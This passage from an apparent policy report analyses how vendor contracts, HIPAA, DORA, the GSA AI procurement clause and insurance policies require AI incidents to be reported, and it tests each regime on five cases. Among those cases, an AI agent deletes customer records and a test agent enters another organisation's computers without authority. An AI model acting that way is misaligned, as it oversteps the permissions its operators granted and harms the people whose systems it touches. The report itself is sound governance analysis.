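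Once notified, the customer may not be free to tell anyone else. Anthropic's confidentiality clause doesn't mention incidents, but it covers information that the recipient would reasonably understand to be confidential, which would usually include an unpublished account of a security failure. The customer could share that account with staff and advisers who need it, and with authorities where the law requires. The customer is freer to disclose what it finds out for itself, because it owns the model's outputs under both the Anthropic and the OpenAI terms. The consultancy could therefore publish its false references, but perhaps not the vendor's private explanation of what caused them.

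OpenAI's ban on public statements about the relationship might complicate even that. A consultancy could safely admit that "an AI tool" invented the references, but naming the supplier would be risky. Both companies also send most disputes to arbitration, which is normally private, so one over late notice is less likely to become public than it would be in court.

### When customers knew and could not speak

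American hospitals had a similar problem with electronic health records, the software that stores patients' notes, prescriptions and test results. Doctors and nurses often saw faults, such as a screen that showed the wrong dose, but vendors' contracts could treat screenshots and descriptions of the software as confidential. A 2011 Institute of Medicine report, *Health IT and Patient Safety*, warned that such terms discouraged users from sharing what they knew about safety risks.

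In 2015, Politico obtained 11 of these contracts, involving six of the largest vendors, through public-records requests to hospitals and health systems in New York City, California and Florida. All but one of the contracts contained a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. The sample was small and came only from institutions subject to records requests, but it showed that the clauses were common among major vendors. Outsiders had found this hard to establish while the contracts were secret.

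Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and a federal rule of 2020 filled in the details. Developers of federally certified health software may not restrict communications about its usability, its security or users' experiences with it, with some exceptions. For example, they may limit the disclosure of features that users don't see and place certain conditions on screenshots. But they may not restrict hospitals from reporting hazards and adverse events to government agencies, accreditation bodies or patient safety organisations. A developer that breaks the rule can lose its certification, which matters commercially because hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to some federal payments.

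This reform works only for faults that customers can see. It doesn't require vendors to reveal what only they know, and a hospital may still choose to stay silent. A similar law for AI would free the consultancy to discuss its false references, but it wouldn't help reveal the weakened update, which perhaps no customer noticed. Business customers of AI vendors generally have no such protection.

### A duty to report everything

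US health privacy law also contains one of the widest notification duties in any industry. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a vendor that handles patient information for a hospital must sign a "business associate agreement" in which it agrees to report any "security incident" it becomes aware of. Federal regulations define a security incident as the attempted or successful unauthorised access, use, disclosure, modification or destruction of information, or interference with a system's operations.

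The agreement applies to some AI services. Microsoft includes it automatically when a hospital or other covered customer puts patient information into the company's cloud. In its May 2025 terms, OpenAI barred customers from processing such information unless they had signed a separate healthcare addendum.

The word "attempted" makes the blocked hijack (D) reportable if the attacker was after patient information in the vendor's system. But automated programs constantly probe computers on the internet. If a vendor recorded 10,000 failed log-ins a day on a system shared by 1,000 hospital customers, sending each customer a separate notice of each attempt would mean 10 million notices a day.

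Lawyers solved this by adding a sentence to the agreement. In it, the vendor declares that unsuccessful attempts such as pings, port scans and failed log-ins happen all the time, that the agreement counts as notice of them, and that the vendor will send no further notice. The AWS exclusion lists much the same events, but under AWS's terms no notice is due, while under the health contracts notice counts as already given.

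The hospital learns nothing from such a notice, because its wording is the same whether the vendor later blocks five attacks or five million, and whether they are random scans or a skilled attempt to hijack the hospital's AI assistant. To be informative, a clause on near misses would have to separate unusual attacks from routine ones. For example, it might require a quarterly count of blocked attacks and prompt notice of any that got past the first layer of defence.

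Even if a contract includes a blanket sentence about failed attempts, HIPAA still requires the vendor to report a breach of unsecured patient information to the hospital without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it.

### Laws that use the vendor relationship

Financial regulators have gone further than data protection law because a supplier's outage can stop a bank from serving its customers even if no data leaks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 30 lists the terms these firms must include in contracts with technology suppliers.

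Every such contract must oblige the supplier to help when an incident related to its service occurs, either free or at a price set in advance. If the service supports a "critical or important function", such as payments, the contract must also set notice periods and reporting duties for any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to deliver the service at the agreed level. It must also give the financial firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

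A hosted AI model would usually count as a technology service under DORA. When the model supports a critical function, the supplier's duty to notify the customer covers more than data breaches, since a "development" can include a failing model or a staffing crisis. But the duty covers only developments that bear on the supplier's ability to deliver, and a model that runs normally while giving bad answers may still meet every agreed service level. A bank that wants to be told about bad answers would need to write accuracy or safety into the service levels.

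DORA doesn't set a deadline in hours for the supplier. But the bank must send its regulator an initial report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The bank therefore has a strong reason to negotiate a short deadline for its suppliers.

In the United States, a rule from three federal banking regulators applies directly to companies that provide certain services to banks, whatever their contracts say. Compliance has been required since May 2022. A provider must notify each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that a computer-security incident has disrupted or degraded those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to do so. The notice goes to a contact named by the bank. If the bank hasn't named one, the provider must notify its chief executive and chief information officer, or two people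 with comparable responsibilities. Banks have 36 hours to notify their regulator of the more serious incidents.

The US trigger covers accidents as well as attacks, provided they actually harm a system or its information. Its four-hour threshold makes it easy to apply, but it excludes almost everything that distinguishes AI incidents from other incidents.

If the customer in each test case were a hospital or a bank, these laws would add the following.

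| Case | HIPAA, for a hospital | DORA Article 30, for a critical function at an EU bank | US rule, for a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the weakened update | No | Possibly, if it threatens agreed service levels | No |
| B, the deleted records | Probably, if they are patient records | Probably | Only if the service is disrupted for four hours or more |
| C, the false references | No | Unlikely | No |
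| D, the blocked hijack | Yes in principle, but a blanket notice may cover it | No | No |
| E, the stray test agent | No | No | No |

None of these laws requires the vendor to tell the public. A bank that receives notice under DORA or the US rule may have to report the incident to its regulator, usually in confidence. HIPAA does lead to some public disclosure, because the US health department publishes a list of patient information breaches affecting 500 or more people. Smaller breaches and failed attempts don't appear on it.

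### What larger buyers ask for

OpenAI's contracts with its suppliers show what a powerful customer can demand. OpenAI (2023) requires a supplier to give notice within 48 hours of any unauthorised processing of OpenAI's data, or any compromise of the systems that protect it. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) extend this to "actual or suspected" incidents, including disruption to the data's availability. By comparison, OpenAI's promise to notify its customers has no fixed number of hours and covers only breaches of personal data.

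Suppliers must also promptly report any "disruption, vulnerability, or emerging threat" that could compromise their service or OpenAI's data, and give advance notice of material changes to their security. They must provide audit logs on request and relevant investigation reports after a breach. If an AI vendor accepted the same terms from its customers, it would have to report the deleted records (B), even if they were stock lists, as long as they were on its systems. The blocked hijack (D) might count as an emerging threat. The weakened update (A) could require advance notice if the parties treated the model's safeguards as part of its security. The terms would not cover the false references, because they deal with the safety of data and services, not the quality of a model's answers.

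The same contract bars a supplier from telling anyone else about a data breach without OpenAI's written consent, except law enforcement where the law requires it. The supplier may notify another customer whose own information was affected, but may not identify OpenAI or explain how the breach relates to OpenAI. So a buyer with strong bargaining power has secured faster and fuller notification for itself while making public disclosure less likely. The restriction makes commercial sense because OpenAI will want to investigate before the news spreads and to control what its customers hear.

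Lawyers who advise buyers of AI recommend terms that cover more than data. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) suggests requiring vendors to be transparent about model updates, safety incidents and material changes, and to keep the logs needed to check compliance. The remedies it lists include service credits, a return to an earlier version of the model, and a right to end the contract after a safety failure. None of these depends on proving a financial loss, so they could apply to near misses. The article also recommends higher liability caps for specific harms such as data breaches.

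It doesn't define "safety incident", however, so a vendor could accept the phrase and later argue that a weakened safeguard isn't an incident until somebody is hurt. To cover the weakened update, the clause would have to name a material reduction in the model's safeguards as a trigger for notice. To cover the false references, it could require notice of any fault the vendor knows is producing invented sources in many customers' work.

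Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists model clauses that buyers can adapt, including sets from the EU, the Australian government, the Society for Computers and Law and the GovAI Coalition. It warns that unrealistic demands on matters such as transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. For an off-the-shelf product, it suggests that buyers compare the vendor's standard terms with what they need. If the terms fall short, buyers often have to accept the gap or choose another vendor. Governments can sometimes override a vendor's commercial terms by law.

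It is hard to establish how often buyers obtain AI-specific notice. The best systematic research on cloud contracts predates both the GDPR and the current generation of AI. *Contracts for Clouds* (Bradshaw, Millard and Walden, 2011) compared 31 sets of standard terms from 27 providers. Most of these providers left customers ultimately responsible for keeping their data confidential and intact. Since then, the GDPR has put a breach-notification duty into every personal-data processing contract it governs, which suggests that legislation can change standard terms faster than individual customers can.

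Hon, Millard and Walden followed with *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), based on interviews with providers, customers and their advisers. Liability was the most negotiated subject, ahead of service levels and of security and privacy. Large customers such as banks and governments were the most likely to win changes. If AI buyers have similar priorities, many will use their bargaining power on the liability cap before they negotiate notice of lesser incidents.

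No comparable survey appears to have counted notice clauses for AI incidents. A model clause shows only that someone thought it worth asking for, and companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate. Public bodies publish more of theirs, so government contracts are better evidence of which terms vendors will accept.

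## What government procurement clauses require AI suppliers to report

Since 19 October 2026, US federal purchasing clause 552.239-7001 has required AI suppliers to tell the government about a change that weakens a model's safety limits within seven days of identifying it. AI vendors' standard contracts do not include this requirement. The clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other federal agencies buy from. The clause covers the weakened update (A), which is below every current statutory threshold.

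The first draft of the clause also required notice of any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours. It is unclear whether that requirement remained. The European Union, Australia and a coalition of US state and local governments have written other clauses, most of them voluntary, that public buyers can use.

### From first draft to mandatory clause

GSA issued its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, the draft followed a memo from the White House budget office, M-25-22, which directs agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts. GSA had meant to add the clause to its next update of the Multiple Award Schedule, a large group of standing contracts from which agencies order goods and services. After vendors asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April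 and left the clause out of that update. It told vendors it would consider relevant comments but not formally respond to them.

GSA released a heavily revised draft on 17 June and held a listening session in July. It received more than 75 comments over the summer, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", an agency-wide departure from its own purchasing regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts. The formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment, so the wording could still change.

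### The 72-hour incident notice

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the contractor or the company supplying its AI to fill in a form for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps agencies deal with cyberattacks, within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident. The reporting company also had to notify the contracting officer and any other contacts the government had named, send them daily updates until it had resolved the incident, and keep relevant logs for at least 90 days. A defence clause on cyber incidents already used the same 72-hour and 90-day periods.

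The first notice had to include whatever the company knew about the nature of the incident, the data affected, the immediate response, the time needed for a full fix and the steps to prevent a repeat. A company could therefore report before it had all the facts.

The draft took its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. Under that law, an event can qualify in either of two ways:

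- it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system;
- it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

Neither requires anyone to suffer harm. If a contractor's employee breaks a security policy by emailing an agency's files to a personal account to work on them at home, that is an incident. The March draft would have required a report of it even if nobody else ever opened the files and the breach cost nothing. By contrast, most types of critical safety incident that California defines require actual harm.

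The word "suspected" also made it harder to delay reporting. In the earlier example of an alert followed by a long internal review, the March clock would have started with the alert if the alert gave reason to suspect an incident.

The definition covers a model's behaviour much less well, because it was written for information security. A chatbot that gives a citizen wrong advice about a tax deadline doesn't obviously jeopardise any information or break a security policy. An agent that misuses permissions it was properly given is a harder case, because the supplier could argue that the agent had "lawful authority". The second part of the definition might still apply if the agent broke the agency's rules on handling data.

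Read literally, the duty also had no geographical or contractual limit. It covered "any" incident and did not require the incident to affect the government's data or the system the government was buying. A large AI developer could therefore have had to report security incidents across its whole business. GSA probably did not intend this, since the rest of the draft is about AI that contractors supply to the government or use in performing the contract.

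### What the final clause keeps

According to a summary by PubKGroup, a publisher of government contracting news, the June draft still included a 72-hour incident notice. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes a different 72-hour duty in the final version, to notify the contracting officer of a "material violation of the clause". The final clause may contain both duties, or the second may have replaced the first.

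| Term | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems in general | Products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Security incidents | Notice within 72 hours of discovery, even if only suspected | Unclear |
| Contractor's own violations | No separate notice | Notice within 72 hours if the violation is material |
| Weakened safeguards or worse outputs | Notice within 7 days of identifying the change | Notice within 7 days of identifying the change |
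| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor responsible for their compliance | Contractor passes the clause to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Conflicting commercial terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, if the supplier broke the draft's rules on unbiased AI | Capped at 25% of the order |

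A requirement to report only violations of the clause would miss many ordinary security failures. If a skilled attacker gets past a supplier's sound defences and copies an agency's files, that is an incident, but the supplier may not have violated the clause. Violation reports would still cover some things that incident reports would miss. For example, both drafts prohibited suppliers from using an agency's prompts to train their commercial models, and a supplier could do this without any intrusion.

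A violation notice also depends more on the supplier's honesty. To send one, a supplier has to conclude that it has materially breached its contract, and then admit this to the official who can suspend its product. An incident notice requires no such admission. Cloud vendors usually state that a notice is not an admission of fault, but that statement would make little sense in a notice of a violation.

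The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those users accept by clicking a button. An AI vendor whose standard terms promise to report "without undue delay" must therefore still meet a fixed federal deadline. It is less clear whether the clause overrides terms that limit damages, since a cap on liability doesn't directly contradict a duty to give notice.

### The seven-day notice

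The requirement to report weakened safeguards remained after both rounds of comments. In the final text, a supplier must report a "material change that materially increases" output bias, reduces safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of the model's outputs. The March wording was similar but referred to "any AI service change", so the change itself did not have to be material. A supplier could now argue that a one-line edit to a model's hidden instructions was too small to be a material change, even if it had a large effect.

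The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and the negative effects found, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends parts of the clause to private buyers. An agency could use this information to decide whether to restrict the model until a fix is available. The supplier must give notice whether or not harm has occurred, so the requirement covers the kind of event for which damages are useless.

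The notice period starts when the supplier identifies the change, so, as Zava points out, the notice gives no advance warning. If a supplier releases an update on 1 June and its tests reveal the weakened safeguards on 20 June, it must notify the government by 27 June, when the update has been in use for almost four weeks. A supplier that never runs the tests may never have anything to report, a problem that Polinsky and Shavell's model predicted.

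GSA addresses this by letting the government test models itself. Agencies may run automated benchmarks on the model as their own staff use it, checking for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities. The supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools. In the terms of the earlier model, testing raises the chance of discovery. An agency that ran 500 dangerous requests through the model every week could notice if refusals fell from 490 to 430, whatever the supplier had told it. But the agency needs suitable tests and staff to run them. In the March draft, the government owned the test results and had no obligation to share its methods.

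Other terms could help an agency notice problems. The final clause requires an administrative audit trail and summaries of the steps a system recorded in reaching an answer, such as the sources it retrieved and the models it used. If an agent deleted an agency's records, these might let staff reconstruct what it did. The requirement covers only functions that the system performs and records. If the system lacks the capability when the government awards the contract, the supplier may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an alternative in the meantime.

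The March draft also required suppliers to set up a channel through which officials could report operational concerns "without requiring incident classification". An official who noticed a minor problem, such as an invented citation, could have told the supplier without first proving that it met a definition of an incident. The draft did not require the supplier to pass the complaint on to other agencies with the same product.

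It also let an agency and a supplier agree to revise some terms for a particular order, including the seven-day notice but not the 72-hour incident notice. A supplier with enough bargaining power could therefore have tried to negotiate away the seven-day notice, which was the only duty aimed specifically at a model's behaviour.

### Companies behind the contractor

Federal agencies often buy AI from a reseller or software firm that uses another company's model. The March draft made the contractor responsible for the other company's compliance, even if the two had no subcontract. This was the feature Tillipman criticised.

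The June draft relied instead on flow-down, meaning that its requirements had to pass through the whole supply chain and would reach developers, operators, integrators and service providers outside the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). This was a problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers may not know who uses them, let alone have a contract with each user. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, called these obligations unworkable for such developers in its comments (PSC, 2026). Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

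GSA largely adopted that principle. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data in connection with the contract. The contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, and must use best efforts to vet them. The contractor can show compliance through the subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks.

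This makes sense for protecting data, but it leaves a gap in reporting changes to a model. If a software firm sends an agency's prompts to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and must accept the clause. If the firm runs a copy of the model on its own servers, the developer may never see government data. If the developer then discovers that its latest release has weakened safety limits, the clause does not require it to tell the firm. The firm's seven days start only when the firm identifies the problem, which could be months later or never.

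The final clause deals more directly with a third-party provider's decision to retire a model. The contractor must tell the government within five business days of receiving the provider's notice. For example, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November. A contractor that received the notice that day and supplied the model to an agency under the clause would have had until 7 October to tell the government. A similar rule for safety problems would be easy to write, but it would still depend on the provider sending a notice.

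### Industry's objections and GSA's changes

Vendors objected to many terms besides reporting. The March draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft withdrew this licence, protected trade secrets from the documentation duties, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. GSA also softened a ban on foreign AI. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes the replacement as a duty to "maximize the use of" models that meet US jurisdiction and control criteria.

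Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections after those changes, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). They included objections to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order and would have required models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC asked for a phased timetable and warned about compliance burdens.

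| Objection | What GSA did |
|---|---|
| The government's licence was too broad | Limited it to the purposes of the contract in June |
| A ban on foreign AI would exclude many components | Replaced it with a preference in June |
| Contractors could not control every company behind a model | Required best efforts in vetting subcontractors |
| Open-weight developers could not accept flow-down | Limited flow-down to companies that handle government data |
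| The "unbiased AI principles" were unworkable | Removed most references to them, but kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Contractors needed a phased start | Made the clause mandatory about three weeks after issuing it |

The seven-day notice changed little during this process, which is modest evidence that suppliers find it acceptable, or at least that they had bigger concerns. Suppliers had not ignored the reporting duties altogether. One legal commentary on the March draft, on LexBlog, warned that its compliance, incident reporting and documentation terms "may create substantial burdens".

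Reactions to the final clause were mixed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called it a significant improvement that would better protect government data (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Tillipman welcomed the removal of most of the language on unbiased AI. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, acknowledged many improvements but thought several terms could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

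If suppliers do stay away, agencies will get no notices from them. A smaller agency might then buy an older product with more faults from a contractor willing to sign, though it would be better informed about those faults. The largest vendors are more likely to sign and dispute the meaning of "material" later. By 5 December 2026, the clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, too short a time to show how many notices suppliers send or whether they send them on time.

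### What late notice costs a supplier

Suspension is the government's quickest remedy. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, but the final clause allows it at any time. An agency can therefore act on a near miss without having to prove a loss, a requirement that is one of the main weaknesses of ordinary contract damages.

But the threat of suspension doesn't by itself encourage reporting. An agency can suspend a product whether the supplier promptly reports a weakened safeguard or hides it, and reporting may even be riskier because it gives the agency a reason to act. To encourage reporting, agencies would need to treat the two cases differently, for example by keeping a product in use under restrictions if the supplier reported the problem on time, and ending the order if the supplier concealed it.

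The clause's rule on who pays to remove a system and its data (decommissioning) adds little pressure to report incidents. It applies after the government ends a contract for cause, and the final text caps the supplier's liability at 25% of the affected order. In the March draft, the supplier owed these costs only if it had failed to follow the unbiased AI principles, so reporting an incident late would not have made it liable for them.

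The triple damages available under the False Claims Act are a stronger deterrent than anything in the clause. A supplier could owe them if it made a false statement of compliance to get paid, though the government would have to prove what the supplier knew.

### Who receives the notices

Everything a supplier reports under the clause goes to the government. The contracting officer receives notice of a material violation, and the March draft would also have sent incident reports to CISA. CISA could notice that several agencies had reported the same fault and warn the rest, whereas a contracting officer sees only one contract.

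Neither route leads automatically to public disclosure. The March draft barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documentation "absent specific legal requirements". People can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts confidential commercial information, and a supplier would probably argue that an unpublished fault in its model qualifies. A researcher might learn from the published clause that suppliers must report weakened safeguards, but be unable to find out whether any has.

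Notification could spread further if private buyers copy the requirement. In a blog post, Zava recommends the seven-day notice for private contracts but warns that most companies lack GSA's bargaining power. Ben Dor and Coglianese hoped for this kind of spread, but one blog post isn't evidence that private vendors have agreed to the notice.

### Model clauses in Europe, Australia and US cities

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI are written for public buyers, who can attach them to a larger contract. The March 2025 edition has two voluntary versions, a full one for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. Under the full version, a supplier that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system doesn't conform to the clauses must immediately correct it and inform the buyer. The full version sets no deadline in hours for the notice.

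"Has reason to consider" is in one respect a better trigger than "identifies", because it can apply even if the supplier never investigates. A supplier that receives 50 complaints about the same fault has reason to think something is wrong, and would find it hard to argue that its duty had not begun.

The scope of the EU trigger depends on the contract's annexes, where the parties set out matters such as the system's intended purpose and level of accuracy. Suppose the annex for a drafting tool requires at least 99% of its citations to refer to real works. If the supplier's tests show that only 95% do, it must inform the buyer, even if the system hasn't been updated and nobody has been harmed. If the annex requires only "appropriate" accuracy, the supplier has much more room to stay silent. The model clauses leave liability and payment to the main contract, so the buyer has to provide its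 own remedy for late notice.

The 2023 "notification of significant events" clause from Australia's finance department covers suppliers of all kinds and doesn't mention AI. A supplier must notify its government customer immediately on learning of an adverse finding by a court, regulator or professional body that could reflect on its fitness or reputation. It must also report other significant matters that may damage the government's reputation or affect compliance with the government's laws and policies. A fault in a model could qualify if it was damaging enough to the government's reputation, but a supplier would often have to guess how the government would see it.

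The Australian government also has model clauses for AI, which agencies can adapt for suppliers that use AI to deliver a service or that build an AI system for an agency. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local agencies in the United States, offers a template vendor agreement that agencies can adapt too. Each agency decides which terms to keep and negotiates them with the vendor, so the reporting duty in the final contract can differ between agencies.

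| Clause | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA, weakened safeguards | Material change that reduces safeguards or worsens outputs | 7 calendar days from identification | US government | Mandatory in the GSA contracts it covers |
| GSA, violations | Material violation of the clause | 72 hours | Contracting officer | Mandatory in the GSA contracts it covers |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Supplier has reason to think the system doesn't conform | No fixed period for notice; correction must be immediate | Public buyer | Voluntary |
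| Australian significant events clause | Adverse official finding, or another significant matter | Immediately on becoming aware | Government customer | Binding where the contract includes it |
| Australian AI model clauses | Depends on the terms the agency selects | Set in the contract | Government customer | Optional |
| GovAI Coalition template | Depends on the agreement the agency negotiates | Set in the contract | State or local agency | Voluntary |

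There appears to be no published count of contracts that contain the voluntary EU or GovAI clauses, or of incident notices that have resulted from them. The closest evidence is a study by Kuehnert and colleagues of the GovAI Coalition's separate form for describing AI products. Some vendors fill in the form, but describing a product commits them to much less than promising to report its failures.

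### The five test cases under public contracts

In applying the clauses to the test cases, we assume the customer is a US federal agency or, in the last column, a European public body using a high-risk system.

| Case | GSA, March draft | GSA, final clause | EU model clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the weakened update | Yes, within 7 days of identification | Yes, if the change is material | Probably, if the contract specifies the safeguards |
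| B, the deleted records | Probably, within 72 hours | Only if it is a material violation, unless the incident notice survives | Probably |
| C, the false references | Only if a change made the model less truthful | No, if the consultancy used the tool internally | Yes, if accuracy falls below the agreed level |
| D, the blocked hijack | Arguably | Unlikely, unless the incident notice survives | No |
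| E, the stray test agent | Yes on a literal reading | Unlikely, unless the incident notice survives | No |

The weakened update is the clearest success for the GSA clause. The main uncertainty is whether the contractor knows about the change. If only the developer discovers it, the seven-day period may not start.

The deleted records (B) would probably have met the March definition, because the agent destroyed information and made it unavailable for part of a day. The records would not have needed to contain personal data, so stock lists would count. Under the final clause's violation notice, the supplier could argue that any violation was immaterial because it restored everything within hours. European buyers would have a good argument that an agent that deletes records by mistake is less robust than the contract requires.

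The final clause doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. This exemption covers a consultancy that writes a report with its own AI tool and delivers the finished document to an agency, as in the case of the false references (C). The March draft would have required a contractor to disclose, within 30 days of award, every AI system used in performing the contract, although GSA intended that draft for contracts to buy AI, not ordinary consulting work. If such a rule had applied, the agency would at least have known to check the references. The Australian significant events clause may be more likely to cover this case, since a government report full of invented sources could easily damage the government's reputation.

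The blocked hijack (D) shows the drawback of a very low threshold. An attempted attack can violate the law even when it fails, so the March draft arguably required a CISA form and daily updates until the supplier resolved the matter. A supplier that blocked 200 such attempts a day would have faced the same problem as health vendors under HIPAA, and lawyers would probably have looked for a similar blanket notice. The EU clauses avoid this because a successful defence is evidence that the system conforms.

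Whether the March draft would have covered the stray test agent (E) depends on how broadly "any" is read. The agent entered another organisation's computers without lawful authority, which fits the federal definition of an incident. Read literally, the draft would have required a developer supplying AI under a GSA contract to report the intrusion to CISA and the contracting officer, even though the agent had nothing to do with the government's work. The organisation it entered would still have had no contractual right to notice, but CISA could have warned it.

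## What insurance policies require to be reported, and who learns of it

An insurance policy can make a company tell its insurer about an incident that no customer, regulator or journalist knows about, because a company that reports too late may have to pay the whole loss itself. But the insurer has little reason to pass the report on to the people affected.

### How a policy creates a duty to report

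Liability insurance covers claims against the policyholder. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, even if the injured person sues years later. A "claims-made" policy covers claims brought while it is in force, often including claims about earlier mistakes. Insurers usually sell cover for professional errors, technology services and data breaches on claims-made terms.

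Occurrence and claims-made policies both make notice a condition of payment, but claims-made policies tend to be stricter. Many require the policyholder to report a claim before the policy ends or shortly afterwards, and US courts often let the insurer refuse to pay a claim reported late, even if the delay did not harm the insurer.

The standard US general liability form, whose wording is public, typically requires notice of an "occurrence" (an accident or repeated exposure to harmful conditions) that "may result in a claim" (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023). This threshold is much lower than the statutory ones because a possible claim is enough to meet it. But general liability policies mainly cover bodily injury and damage to physical property, so most wrong answers from a chatbot would not count.

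Claims-made policies often include a "notice of circumstances" provision, under which a policyholder can report an event likely to lead to a claim before anyone makes one. If a claim follows, even years later, the insurer treats it as if it were made on the date of the notice. Some policies require this notice and others only permit it.

Suppose an AI vendor's claims-made policy runs from 1 January to 31 December 2026. On 2 November the vendor releases the weakened update (A). On 16 November its engineers find that the model has answered 40 drug-dose questions it should have refused, all through one customer's health app. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The vendor notifies its insurer on 20 November, and a patient sues on 15 April 2027. The 2026 policy covers the lawsuit because the vendor gave notice while it was in force. Without that notice, the claim would have fallen under the vendor's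 2027 policy, which might exclude AI or any problem the vendor already knew about when the policy began.

A notice of circumstances can therefore cover a less serious incident that every current statute leaves out. The notice has to be specific, because insurers usually ask for the date, the people affected and the reason to expect a claim. A vendor can't protect itself by sending a list of every known bug. If the engineers had found the loosened limits but no dangerous answers, the insurer might have rejected the notice as too speculative.

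Reporting an incident may also raise the vendor's premium. Suppose the vendor sees a 5% chance of a lawsuit for which the policy would pay $400,000. Notifying the insurer then protects cover worth $20,000 on average. If the insurer responds by adding $10,000 a year to the premium for three years, reporting costs $30,000, and the vendor does better by not reporting unless the chance of a lawsuit exceeds 7.5%. The premium increase adds to the reporting costs in the earlier economic model.

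Renewal forms commonly ask whether the applicant knows of anything that could lead to a claim, and the company can lose its cover if it answers falsely. An insurer may therefore learn about an incident at renewal, months after it happened.

### AI exclusions and what they do to reporting

Most insured AI incidents probably fall under policies that don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by authors from insurers, AI companies and research groups, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. The exposure is concentrated in cyber, directors' and officers', general liability and technology errors policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insurers call this "silent" cover because the policies neither expressly include nor exclude the risk. As long as the cover stays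 silent, the policies' ordinary notice conditions apply to AI incidents.

Insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability that took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), and state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. But by August, data reported in Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) showed 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force.

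One of the broadest exclusions, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, bars cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's complaint mentions AI. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new wording covers.

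An exclusion weakens the incentive to report, since a company gains little from notifying an insurer that won't pay. If the exclusion is worded as broadly as Berkley's, a company that hopes to keep its cover also has a reason to describe a deletion by an AI agent as a "software error" and leave the agent out. But a company that expects an exclusion at its next renewal has a reason to report every credible problem while its old policy still applies. Insurers could therefore receive a burst of AI notices late in a policy year, followed by very few.

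### Policies written for AI

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, though the market is small. These policies pay out for widely different events, so the incidents that a policyholder has reason to report would also differ from policy to policy.

| Product | What it covers | Incident most likely to prompt a report |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure, sold since 2018 | A model performing below an agreed level | A measured fall in accuracy, even if nobody has complained |
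| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies and regulatory violations | A false answer that has caused a loss |
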